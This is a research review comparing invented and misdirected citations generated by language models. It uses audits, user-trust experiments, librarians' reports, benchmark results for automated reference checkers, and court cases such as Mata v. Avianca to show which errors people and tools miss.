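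The 33% isn't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 64%, because it is a share of all 100 citations, some of which may have had no identifier. If so, the share of identifiers that led to another paper was higher than 33%. Ansari labelled the citations alone. They came from GPTZero, a commercial detection company whose software may find some kinds of bad reference more easily than others.

The mix was different in computing education. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. They found no trace of the cited work for 13. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, always including at least some invented authors. One credits a well-known paper on AI code generation to three prominent researchers who didn't write it. Its DOI is correct, so the reference is distorted but still leads to the right paper.

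The share of wholly invented references was 43% in computing education and 66% at NeurIPS. Neither sample is large, and the search methods differed. Denny and colleagues looked for real titles with the wrong authors, so they were more likely to find them.

Audits can also report that a reference points to nothing when it points to a real work. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, re-examined 50 survey papers about language models. The first version of the study had reported that 17.0% of their citations could not be resolved, and took this as evidence of widespread hallucination. It classed 939 citations as phantoms, but re-examination found that none were fabricated. The software had made several mistakes, such as treating the text after a valid DOI as part of the DOI. It had also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers.

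For the new audit, İlter read the references from the papers' source files instead of their PDFs and checked the doubtful ones by hand. Of 9,012 checkable references, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated. Nine of the 13 combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and a changed title or venue, and two of those nine had the real work's correct arXiv number. The first version had extracted nothing from the papers containing nine of the 13, so its software missed most of the real cases in addition to raising hundreds of false alarms.

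### How far present data can separate the two kinds

Two references whose working identifiers belong to other papers can get opposite labels if one has a real title and the other has an invented one. The table shows how five studies would classify them.

| Study | Invented title, another paper's identifier | Real title, another paper's identifier |
|---|---|---|
| *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* | Fabricated, with a separate count of where the DOIs led | Real, with a DOI error |
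| *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* | Valid | Valid |
| The *Lancet* audit (references with a PMID only) | Fabricated | Reference error |
| *LLM hallucinations in the wild* | Not found | Found |
| *GhostCite* | Invalid | Valid |

Researchers can count invented titles across millions of papers, but they have much less data on where invented identifiers lead. The study by Linardon and colleagues and the Dimensions experiment covered 45 wrong DOIs in total, of which 25 led to other works and 20 led nowhere. These results show that it isn't rare for an invented DOI to lead to a real work, but they aren't enough to give a general rate, especially since the rate for Gemini-2.0-flash-lite on Bangladesh must have been close to zero.

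Future audits could fix this by recording separately whether the work described in each reference exists and whether the identifier is missing, is dead, is correct or belongs to another work. Several of these research teams already had both facts for some of their references but combined them into a single label.

If a model cites a real paper with every detail correct, all five studies in the table would count the reference as good, even if it isn't the paper the writer needed.

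## Which kind do people fail to notice?

No published experiment seems to have given people both kinds of bad reference and counted how many of each they noticed. Li and Aral (2025) came closest in *Human Trust in AI Search*, but they measured trust instead of detection. The other evidence is also indirect and comes from trust ratings, mouse movements, classrooms and librarians' experience.

Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults nine answers from Google's AI search tool, on questions such as whether gun control affects crime. Participants rated their trust in each answer on a seven-point scale. One group of 785 people saw the answers with clickable links to sources. For each person in this group, the researchers picked three answers at random from seven of the nine and replaced one link in each with a bad one. The bad link was broken for five of the seven questions and opened an irrelevant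 page for the other two.

Adding links raised trust by 0.09 points. A broken link lowered it by 0.02 and an irrelevant one by 0.01, and either change could easily be chance. The estimate for irrelevant links is very imprecise because only two questions had them. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.14 to a rise of 0.12, so an irrelevant link might cancel the whole benefit of having links without this experiment detecting it.

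Most participants probably never opened the bad links. Participants who had links made only about a third of a click more per page than those who had none, including clicks on good links. Participants spent the most time on the first page, but Li and Aral found no sign that those who had a bad link there trusted the answer less.

One answer had an irrelevant source before the researchers changed anything. When they asked Google about government policy to fight inflation, its answer cited an article on how governments fight deflation. This was one of only three questions, out of nine, where adding links significantly raised trust.

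### Random citations in a chatbot's answers

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested irrelevant citations more thoroughly but did not include dead links for comparison. They recruited 303 people online, who each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five.

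The citations were bracketed numbers, and hovering over one showed a web address. For 110 participants, the addresses came from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer. For another 87, they were drawn at random from the citations for earlier participants' questions, which made them wrong-object references.

Answers without citations got an average trust rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that making them random lowered it by 0.27. Answers with random citations were therefore trusted about 0.13 points more than answers with none.

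Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but both estimates have a standard error of about 0.09, so a gain of 0.13 could be chance. The analysis also treated each participant's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the results look more precise than they are.

Participants rarely checked citations. They hovered over one in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.77%), and only 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one during the experiment. People shown five citations per answer were more likely to check than those shown one (59 of 101 people, compared with 24 of 96).

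When people checked a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than an answer with no citation. The average trust ratings were 7.55 and 7.73 (p = 0.38, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 38% of the time). People may have noticed that the address was irrelevant and stopped giving the answer credit for its source. But people who trusted an answer less were also more likely to check it, so some of the low ratings may come from doubts they already had.

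The 0.27-point loss doesn't clearly show how much people noticed. Random and relevant citations looked identical until somebody hovered over one, so the loss should come from people who had checked. Yet people checked only about one answer in ten, and when they checked random citations, they rated the answers roughly 0.7 points below answers with relevant citations. Averaged over all the answers, that explains less than 0.1 points of the loss. Some people might have stayed suspicious after one bad citation, but Ding and colleagues found no significant drop in trust on the questions that followed a check. Much of the loss may come from a difference between the two groups of people.

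### Readers who stop at the link

Ansari argues that a working link reassures people. This applies to readers who check only whether a link works, as some of the NeurIPS reviewers may have done. Such readers see an error message when a link is dead, but a link to the wrong article seems to confirm the reference.

Other readers would notice different things:

| What the reader does | Dead link | Link to an unrelated page |
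|---|---|---|
| Ignores the link | Misses it | Misses it |
| Hovers to see the address | Usually misses it | May notice, if the address names the subject |
| Opens the link but doesn't read the page | Sees that it is broken | Misses it |
| Opens the link and compares the titles | Sees that it is broken | Sees that it is the wrong page |

The dead link is clearly easier to spot only in the third row. In the second row, the unrelated page may be easier to spot. An address that ends in "best-hiking-boots" looks odd under an answer about the moon, while a dead address can contain all the right words. The wording of the address is less helpful with DOIs, which rarely name the subject.

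Most chatbot users seem to belong in the first row. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system. ChatGPT's users were the most active, hovering about 22% of the time and clicking about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references, such as Qwen.

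Because readers open so few links, the kind of reference can make only a limited difference to what they notice. Suppose they open 12% of links and never look at the address first. Even if every dead link they opened alerted them and no unrelated page did, they would catch only 12% of the dead links and none of the links to unrelated pages. The difference could be much larger among people who open every link, such as teachers marking a short assignment.

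Researchers may check less than they think. In *GhostCite*'s survey, which had 94 usable responses, 87% of researchers said they always verify citations that come from AI, but 42% said they copy bibliography entries without checking them.

A link can also be a sign that a reference is invented. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* notes that in Walters and Wilder's experiment, GPT-3.5 attached links to 18% of the works it invented but only 5% of the real ones. Anyone who took a link as a sign of care would have trusted the wrong references. The pattern may not hold for newer models.

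In the University of Sydney's *When a real reference isn't real evidence*, a teacher there describes an assignment in which engineering students had to find sources for values such as cell density and quote the relevant passages. A few students cited papers that didn't seem to exist, and others cited real papers with quotes that weren't in them. The teacher could often spot a nonexistent paper fairly quickly, but an invented quote was much harder to catch because the teacher had to open the paper, search for the words and sometimes read whole sections.

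The teacher's experience supports the idea that a real source takes longer to rule out. But the students meant to cite those real papers, so these were unsupported citations. A mismatched DOI is much easier to catch because the titles clash, so the teacher's experience is a better guide to consistent wrong references than to mismatched DOIs.

### A search engine that confirmed a made-up article

Jenna DeLuca, the scientific integrity officer at the organization that runs the International Science and Engineering Fair, tested what would happen to a student who checked a reference by searching for it. According to Science News Explores' *Don't trust AI for help with citations, science-fair judges warn*, judges had disqualified several finalists' projects in 2025 because of bad references. Some references had the right title and journal but the wrong authors, and others named journals that didn't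 exist.

DeLuca combined details from two real citations into one false citation and searched for it on Google. The AI summary at the top of the results described it as a real article. A student would have had to scroll well past the summary to discover the mistake.

DeLuca's test showed that a reference made of real pieces can pass a check by someone who reads only the top of the page. The real pieces probably helped, since a search for them would find two real papers for the summary to draw on. But DeLuca tried only one citation and didn't search for a wholly invented one, which might have got the same answer.

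In another test, DeLuca gave a chatbot a list of real references and asked it only to format them, but the chatbot added false details. A student who had read every source could therefore still hand in incorrect references, and would have little reason to check them again.

### Proving that something doesn't exist

A failed search doesn't prove that something doesn't exist, which is a particular problem for archives. Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books* quotes a notice from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose archive had been receiving requests for documents it couldn't find. The notice says a failed search "does not mean that the ICRC is withholding information" and lists other possible explanations, including an incomplete citation, a document in another institution and an AI hallucination. The archive can't easily tell these apart,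 so it suggests that the person asking check where the reference came from.

Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia estimates that chatbots generate about 15% of the reference questions the library gets by email, and many of these include invented citations. She says that people often don't believe librarians who tell them a record doesn't exist. 404 Media interviewed a reference librarian, Eddie Kristan, who had been getting requests for nonexistent books since late 2022. The requests increased in 2025 after two American newspapers printed a summer reading list that a freelancer had made with AI. Ten of the 15 books on the list were invented but attributed to real authors, which gave readers good reason to think the books were real.

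These reports show that a reference to nothing can waste a lot of time and still leave the person who asked unconvinced. But the librarians had usually worked out what was wrong, so the reports aren't evidence that librarians overlook such references.

A reference to a nonexistent article is easier to expose when it names a real journal issue. Retraction Watch reports that Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian in England, tried to find two of a paper's references for a colleague. She looked in the journal issues where the articles should have been and found different ones. An issue has a fixed table of contents, so this was much stronger evidence than an empty search result. She then searched for the paper's other references and found that 12 of the 14 didn't exist.

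The paper's author had also been unsure whether a reference she couldn't find was fake. She told Retraction Watch that AI tools had put false references into her drafts, and that she had kept some to verify later in case they were real but hard to find. She said she then accidentally submitted the wrong draft. The reviewers didn't catch the false references.

Even careful checkers can't always tell whether a reference is real. For *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), *Nature*'s news team manually checked the 100 publications that a commercial tool had picked out as the most suspicious of more than 4,000. They tried the link or DOI first, then searched the web, then the cited journal's archives. They found that 65 publications had at least one reference to something that didn't seem to exist, and that the suspicious references in 22 others were genuine.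 The remaining 13 stayed unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

References to nothing can also go unnoticed for years when nobody looks them up. Gizmodo reports that in 2017 a professor at Middlesex University found at least 400 papers citing "The art of writing a scientific article", which was filler text. People made this mistake before chatbots existed, evidently without trying to read the article.

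### Students who had to check

According to the University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It*, students in two of the university's chemistry courses wrote essays with AI tools and had to verify every reference the tools suggested. A librarian had already warned them about invented references and shown them how to check. Of 456 references, 47% had at least one false detail, most often the year, issue or volume.

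Fabricated references still appeared in the final version of 49% of the students' reports. Many students spent more than an hour checking references and working the AI's text into their own. The library suggests that students may have been short of time, overconfident or not interested enough to follow through, so the 49% doesn't measure how many errors they failed to notice. Some may have found a bad reference and left it in because replacing it meant finding another source.

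The published results don't show whether the surviving references pointed to nothing or to the wrong article. They do show that only 58% of the references students could confirm as real were relevant to the essay. The other 42% would pass any check that the work exists and its details match, so a student could reject them only by reading enough to see that they were about something else.

One student complained that none of the papers the AI cited existed and that searching for similar ones took up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. The student noticed the problem only after a long search.

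### When the real thing belongs to somebody

When a false reference names a real author, that person may see it and recognize the error. Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited him. Naddaf and Quill report that the cited title resembled one of his preprints, but the citation listed the journal as *Nature* and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint. Cabanac reported the error in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. One of the dental paper's authors said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference and that it had got into the draft by accident. If the citation had named an invented author, nobody would have received a notification.

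That kind of alert doesn't always stop the error from spreading. Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, was editing a journal when he found a submission that cited a nonexistent paper under his name, "Education governance and datafication". He looked it up and found several versions, with different co-authors, dates and journals. One version had been cited by 42 other papers, and Science News Explores reports that the number later rose to at least 77. Williamson says most of the papers citing it are of poor quality.

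With phone numbers, the harm falls on a stranger. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records a UK case in which someone asked Meta's AI assistant how to contact a train company and got a private individual's number. In *To avoid admitting ignorance*, a news report on the case, a Meta spokesperson said the number was already on the man's business website and had the same first five digits as the company's helpline.

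The shared digits could mean that the assistant reproduced the number from the website, or that it got the common beginning right and made up the rest, as with an invented DOI.

Similar cases have kept occurring. Gizmodo (2026) mentions a software developer in Israel who started getting customer service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* described a Spanish engineer who had heard from at least eight people in three months who were trying to reach pharmacies and other businesses. Gemini or ChatGPT had given them his number.

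When a chatbot gives out a wrong phone number, the caller usually finds out quickly, whether the line is dead or a stranger answers, so the two errors may be equally easy to notice. A number that works also disturbs the stranger, who can correct each caller but can't stop the chatbot from giving it out again.

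## Which kind do automated reference checkers miss?

An automated checker can open every link, which people rarely do, so what it misses depends mainly on how it uses the page or record it finds. A checker that only tests whether an identifier works will miss every reference that points to the wrong real thing. One that compares the record with the rest of the reference can catch most references whose details don't match, but it will miss those whose details all describe the same wrong source.

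### Checks from shallow to deep

Many people keep their references in programs such as Zotero and EndNote, which don't do this kind of checking. Abbonato (2026) points out in *CheckIfExist* that these programs store a reference with an invented DOI or journal alongside genuine ones without warning the user.

The shallowest checks cover only the form of a reference, so an invented reference passes if it is well formed. A program can recalculate an ISBN's check digit, or flag a future publication year or an author called "John Doe", without consulting a registry.

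The next check is a lookup, which exposes a dead DOI but passes *Introduction to Algorithms* with the ISBN of *The C Programming Language*.

A checker can also retrieve the record and compare its title, authors and venue with those in the reference. If an ISBN belongs to a different book, the titles won't match, which reveals the error. Legal checkers compare case names in the same way. A strict comparison also catches references that get details of a real work wrong, such as a paper listed with the wrong authors.

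The most thorough check is to read the source alongside the passage that cites it. Less thorough checks cannot expose an unsupported citation, or a bare DOI that leads to a real paper on the wrong subject.

In the table, each checker also does the checks in the rows above it.

| Deepest check | Unresolvable | Mismatched | Consistent wrong | Distorted | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Only if malformed | No | No | Only obvious placeholders | No |
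| Lookup | Yes | No | No | Only obvious placeholders | No |
| Comparison | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if strict | No |
| Reading the source | Yes | Yes | If the text shows what the writer meant | Yes, if strict | Yes |

### A live link to the wrong page

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* reports the largest test of links from search-equipped models, which checked only whether each link worked. Researchers collected 168,021 web addresses that three models cited in answers to experts' questions in 32 fields. A program requested each address and counted most error messages and failed connections as failures. About 8.2% of the addresses failed. In a companion test of ten models, the program also searched for each failed address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and the researchers counted those with no archived copy as hallucinated.

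The program never compared the page with the citation, so an address that opened the wrong page counted as a success. Suppose a model gives 100 links, of which 80 open the right page, 10 are dead and 10 open the wrong page. The measured failure rate would be 10%, although 20% of the links are bad. A model whose invented addresses often open real pages would look more reliable than one whose invented addresses are all dead.

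Checking web addresses doesn't catch hijacked identifiers, because their addresses work. The arXiv number in Ansari's few-shot learning example opens a real survey, so the program would mark it as live. This contradicts the claim in the paper's appendix that checking addresses catches all five of Ansari's categories of fabricated citation, including identifier hijacking, because each produces a nonexistent or invalid address.

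The remedy the researchers tested has the same gap. They gave three models a tool that checks whether an address works, and let them replace bad addresses while answering 435 questions. The share of non-resolving addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

That is a large reduction in dead links, but any page that loads passes the tool's check. Suppose the model in the example above replaces its ten dead links with links to five right pages and five wrong ones. The measured failure rate falls from 10% to zero, while the true rate falls from 20% to 15%, and the number of links to wrong pages rises from 10 to 15. The researchers didn't check the content of the replacement pages, so nobody knows how often a wrong page replaced a dead link.

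Lookups can also raise false alarms, because many publishers' websites block automated requests. The researchers used a real browser to open 600 addresses that their tool couldn't classify, and found that only 11% were dead.

### HALLMARK's comparison of checkers

Kim and colleagues built HALLMARK to show which kinds of error each checker catches. It has 2,526 entries: 1,036 good ones, nearly all for papers from five machine learning conferences, and 1,490 bad ones with 14 types of error. The researchers made most of the bad entries by altering real ones, for example by changing the title "Attention Is All You Need" to "Attention Is All You Want". They also included references invented by language models and 108 hallucinated citations that other people had found in real papers. The main results come from a set of 606 bad entries and 513 good ones.

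A checker whose only lookup was by DOI caught 21.8% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the good ones. Most of its catches came from format checks, which ran before the lookup and flagged faults such as placeholder authors and future dates. On its own, the lookup caught only entries with invented DOIs, which made up 38 of the 606 bad entries, or about 6%.

Kim and colleagues also asked language models to judge each entry without looking anything up. GPT-5.1 flagged all 60 entries in a group that contained both wholly invented works and real DOIs with invented details. It had no way to open the DOIs, so it presumably flagged titles and authors it didn't recognize. The result therefore doesn't show that it can spot a DOI that belongs to another paper. It also flagged 41% of the good entries, and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which appeared after its training data ended.

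The best comparison of the two kinds comes from bibtex-updater, a rule-based checker that searches several databases and compares each field of a reference with the record it finds.

| Error | Class | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Dead DOI on a real paper | Unresolvable | 100% |
| Wholly invented work | Unresolvable | 100% |
| Real DOI with an invented title and authors | Mismatched | 100% |
| Real paper with another paper's authors | Distorted | 98.5% |
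| Real paper with a slightly altered title | Distorted | 88.5% |
| Real paper with the wrong venue | Distorted | 44.7% |

The checker caught every dead DOI and every mismatched one, so this test provides no evidence that a comparison misses references that point to the wrong thing more often than dead ones. But the test had only 26 mismatched entries, so the true detection rate for them could plausibly be as low as 87%. Kim and colleagues also developed the checker alongside the benchmark, and they treat its scores as an upper limit on its performance elsewhere.

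The mismatched entries were also fairly easy to catch. Their titles and authors were invented, so a checker could search for the title and find nothing, without opening the DOI. HALLMARK has no separate type for a correctly described paper with another paper's DOI. It also doesn't test references that are internally consistent but wrong for the text citing them, because its entries come without that text.

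### Checkers that start from the title

A reference can describe a real paper correctly but give another paper's DOI, as some of GPT-4o's citations to real works may have done in the study by Linardon and colleagues. A checker that searches for the title first will find the real paper and may never check the DOI.

Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a checker that works this way. A language model splits each citation into its title, authors, journal and year, and the program searches the database Semantic Scholar for similar papers. It then scores the best match out of 100:

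score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

Each part is a similarity from 0 to 100. A citation that scores 80 or more counts as verified, one from 60 to 79 as partial, and anything lower as likely hallucinated. The score doesn't include DOIs or arXiv numbers, so a correctly described paper should score close to 100 even if the citation gives the wrong DOI.

The researchers tested the checker on the same 100 NeurIPS citations that Ansari classified. It rated 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and six as verified. Of the 100 citations, 33 had a working identifier for the wrong paper. Because the checker verified only six citations in total, it did not verify at least 27 of those 33. It could flag them without using the identifiers because most of the citations also had invented authors or titles.

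The checker identified partial citations mainly by comparing authors. Among the 28 partial citations, title similarity averaged 93.6, but author similarity averaged only 8.1. A citation with a perfect title and no matching authors or journal scores exactly 60, which keeps it out of the verified group. If the program can't extract any authors or a journal, it uses the title score in their place, so a citation that consists of little more than a real title can score 100. Neralla and colleagues tested no good references, so the checker's false-positive rate is unknown.

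Even a checker that compares identifiers can skip that comparison to save time. The one in *CiteAudit* stores citations it has already verified. If a new citation has a similarity above 0.92 to one of them, the checker accepts it without searching further. A citation that differs from a verified one only in a few digits of its DOI might well pass.

### Real ChatGPT citations

Kim and colleagues also tested checkers on citations that ChatGPT had produced. They took 341 journal citations, 172 good and 169 bad, from the collection that Walters and Wilder had checked by hand in 2023. The rule-based checker caught every invented work but did much worse on real works with wrong details.

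| Error | Citations | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Invented work | 139 | 139 (100%) |
| Real work, wrong journal | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| Real work, altered title | 13 | 10 (77%) |
| Real work, wrong authors | 12 | 3 (25%) |

In all 12 of its misses, the checker found the real paper but did not flag the difference. It had caught 98.5% of the wrong authors in HALLMARK's own entries. That is possibly because the researchers had replaced the whole author list in those entries, while ChatGPT's mistakes may have been smaller.

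The missed citations are distorted references, which still lead a reader to the right work, so they aren't evidence that checkers miss references that point to the wrong one. Most of the citations in Walters and Wilder's collection had no link, so the test can't measure how well checkers catch identifiers that lead to the wrong paper. The samples are also tiny. With three of 12 wrong-author citations caught, the true detection rate for that error could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 53%.

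GPT-4's errors were harder to catch than GPT-3.5's. The rule-based checker caught 99% of GPT-3.5's bad citations but 84% of GPT-4's. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged the citations from memory, caught 94% and 58%, respectively. GPT-4 invented fewer works, so more of its bad citations referred to real works but contained small errors. Some of Sonnet's apparent misses were citations it declined to judge.

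If this trend continues in newer models, distorted references will make up a larger share of what checkers miss. We can't tell from the trend whether mismatched references will also get harder to catch.

Letting a language model, GPT-5.1, call the rule-based checker as a tool helped. With the checker, GPT-5.1 caught all the altered titles it judged and four of the seven wrong-author citations it judged. It gave no verdict on the other five wrong-author citations.

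### Real works that look invented

Checkers also make the opposite mistake of flagging a real work as invented because a database doesn't list it. To measure how much this depends on the rule for flagging, Kim and colleagues searched Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for the title of each HALLMARK entry, then applied three rules to the same search results.

| Rule | Bad entries caught | Good entries wrongly flagged |
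|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Flag if fewer than half have it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

arXiv lists only preprints, so many real papers are missing from it. The strictest rule avoids most of these false alarms, but it misses bad entries whose titles are real.

Comparing the other fields catches most of the bad references that would otherwise be missed. The rule-based checker, which flags contradictions as well as missing works, caught 82.0% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the good ones. It used a slightly different set of databases, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result suggests that flagging a mismatched reference is less likely to be a mistake than flagging one that seems to point to nothing.

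The checker also wrongly flagged 13 of the 172 good ChatGPT citations because of contradictions such as different punctuation in a subtitle or a gap between the online and print publication years.

When GPT-5.1 could search databases, it caught 96.7% of HALLMARK's bad entries but wrongly flagged 47.8% of the good ones, because it tended to flag an entry as soon as one search failed. A program can also wrongly flag good entries when a database is temporarily unavailable, if it treats a failed connection as a missing record.

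Messy references make false alarms more likely. In *CiteAudit*, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of 3,586 good references taken from official bibliographic records, but 1,379 of 2,889 (48%) taken from real manuscripts and preprint sites. The researchers found that commercial models didn't reliably search even when told to. Their own checker, which runs the searches as separate steps, wrongly flagged 5% of the good real-world references and caught 95% of the bad ones.

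In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) report similar problems. They ran five public checkers on 104 references from three documents, after verifying by hand that 33 were bad and 71 were good. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 bad references but wrongly flagged 36 good ones. HalRef flagged 73% of the bad references and 75% of the good ones, so its flags were no evidence of an error. Some of the checkers' mistakes came from programs that misread the references in PDF files. The bad references included dead and incorrect DOIs, but the published totals don't separate them.

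### How many flags are right

In HALLMARK's main test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a detection rate of 0.476 and a false-positive rate of 0.050. If 2% of references are bad, then in every 1,000 references it would flag about 9.5 of the 20 bad ones and 49 of the 980 good ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, would be about 16% (9.5 of 58.5).

In general, if *p* is the share of references that are bad, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate, then

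precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A flag multiplies the odds that a reference is bad by *d*/*f*, which is 9.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table gives the precision of each checker. The first six rows come from tests by Kim and colleagues, and the other five from tests by Badalova and Mayr.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, then Sonnet 4.6 for doubtful cases | 99% | 4% | 35% |
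| Rule-based checker alone | 82% | 5% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| DOI lookup with format checks | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 4% |
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 4% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 4% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 4% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 2% |

The two test sets contain different errors, so small gaps between the top six and the bottom five mean little. The language models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But even with the best combination in the table, about two in three flags would be wrong.

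The 2% figure is an assumption, and the real rate may be lower. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates 0.39% for arXiv. At that rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision would fall from 16% to under 4%, or about one correct flag in 28. Someone would have to check each flag by hand before accusing an author.

### Checkers that read the source

Some newer checkers compare the cited source with the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* summarizes several, including SemanticCite and CiteGuard. SemanticCite reads the full text of a source and classifies whether it supports, partly supports or doesn't support the claim, with a weighted accuracy of 84%. In a test of identifying which paper a passage cites, CiteGuard was right 68% of the time, close to the 70% for people.

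CiteGuard's task is close to what a checker must do to catch a consistent wrong reference. If a passage about grand juries ends with a bare DOI, the checker must identify what kind of paper belongs there to detect that the DOI leads to the wrong one. This should be easy when the DOI leads to a paper about asbestos, but it gets harder when the wrong paper is on a related subject, which is likely when a model gets the journal's part of the DOI right and makes up the last few digits.

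Paywalls also make errors harder to catch. On MisCiteBench, a set of 6,350 citations that misuse their sources, accuracy was nearly perfect when the checker could read the cited paper but fell to between 66% and 80% when the paper was behind a paywall. Titles and abstracts are usually free to read, so a paywall should make it less difficult to catch a DOI that leads to an unrelated subject than a citation that misstates what the right paper found.

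## What do invented and misdirected case citations do in court?

In two well-known cases from 2023, judges or opposing lawyers looked up twelve invented citations, and all twelve led to real but unrelated decisions or orders. In both cases, the other side's lawyers still noticed the problem in the ordinary course of writing their replies.

### The parts of a case citation

Like the grand jury citation, "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)" gives the parties' names, a volume and first page, a court (the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court) and a year. Liu and colleagues, who use this example, explain that the second page number, 767, is a pincite, which marks the relevant passage. Decisions fill a volume from end to end, so a made-up page number usually falls partway through a decision.

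Many decisions never appear in a printed volume, and lawyers cite them by a number from Westlaw, a commercial database. Liu and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania brief that cited a state court decision of 27 March 2019 as "2019 WL 1396975". That number belongs to a federal decision from New York, dated one day later.

### Three citations in a Texas bail appeal

Allen Michael Lee faced three charges of sexually assaulting a child and couldn't pay his $400,000 bail. He asked a Texas appeals court to lower it to $15,000 or release him. Chief Justice Gray explains in *Ex parte Lee* (2023) that Lee's lawyer relied on three published cases, none of which existed as cited.

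| Citation in the brief | What is on that page | Real cases with that name from the same court |
|---|---|---|
| Ex parte Vasquez, 248 S.W.3d 454 (2008) | A Texas case arising from a divorce, which starts ten pages earlier | None since 1986 |
| Ex parte Clayton, 592 S.W.2d 494 (1979) | A Missouri property dispute, which starts six pages earlier | From 1907 and 1961 |
| Ex parte Martinez, 340 S.W.3d 642 (2011) | A Missouri divorce, which starts four pages earlier | From 2011, at 330 S.W.3d 891 |

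The name and the page number lead to different real cases. The Martinez citation is the most deceptive, because anyone who searched by name would have found a decision from the right court and year. That decision is about whether a lawyer did an adequate job in a murder trial, so it wouldn't have helped Lee.

The prosecutors traced all three citations and told the court what they found. Lee's lawyer neither disputed this nor corrected the brief. Gray suspected AI but had no information about how the errors arose, so he neither ordered the lawyer to explain them nor reported him to the state bar. Lee bore the consequences, because the court ruled that his brief contained nothing for it to review and left his bail unchanged.

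### The real cases behind Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, which argued that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, and it invented several. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) records what actually appears at nine of the invented citations. Six of the nine came from the text of Varghese, a fake opinion that ChatGPT had also written.

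| Invented case | Court and year given | Real decision on that page | Pages after its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varghese v. China Southern Airlines | Eleventh Circuit, 2019 | J.D. v. Azar, D.C. Circuit, 2019 | 48 |
| Miller v. United Airlines | Second Circuit, 1999 | Greenleaf v. Garlock, Third Circuit, 1999 | 14 |
| Petersen v. Iran Air | District of Columbia trial court, 2012 | United States v. ISS Marine Services, same court, 2012 | 0 |
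| Holliday v. Atlantic Capital | Eleventh Circuit, 1984 | Gibbs v. Maxwell House, same court, 1984 | 0 |
| General Wire Spring v. O'Neal Steel | Fifth Circuit, 1977 | United States v. Clerkley, Fourth Circuit, 1977 | 4 |
| Hyatt v. North Central Airlines | Eleventh Circuit, 1996 | Two brief orders, same court | Not given |
| Zaunbrecher v. Transocean | Eleventh Circuit, 2014 | Witt v. Metropolitan Life, same court, 2014 | 9 |
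| Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines | Eleventh Circuit, 2008 | Miccosukee Tribe v. United States, same court, 2008 | 2 |
| In re BDC 56 | New Hampshire bankruptcy court, 2005 | In re 652 West 160th, New York bankruptcy court, 2005 | 11 |

The year is right in all eight rows where Castel dates the real decision, and the court is right in five of the nine rows. Volumes come out in date order, so a model that has learned roughly which volumes belong to which years will usually get the year right. For Petersen and Holliday, the court, year and first page all match the real decision, but the name does not. Petersen also came with a docket number and a Lexis database number, each of which belonged to yet another real case.

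The Varghese text also cited real cases, with their correct names and page numbers, for things they don't say. One of them, In re Rimstat, is about punishing lawyers for misconduct and doesn't discuss the bankruptcy rule. Checking whether the parts of that citation match each other would not reveal the error.

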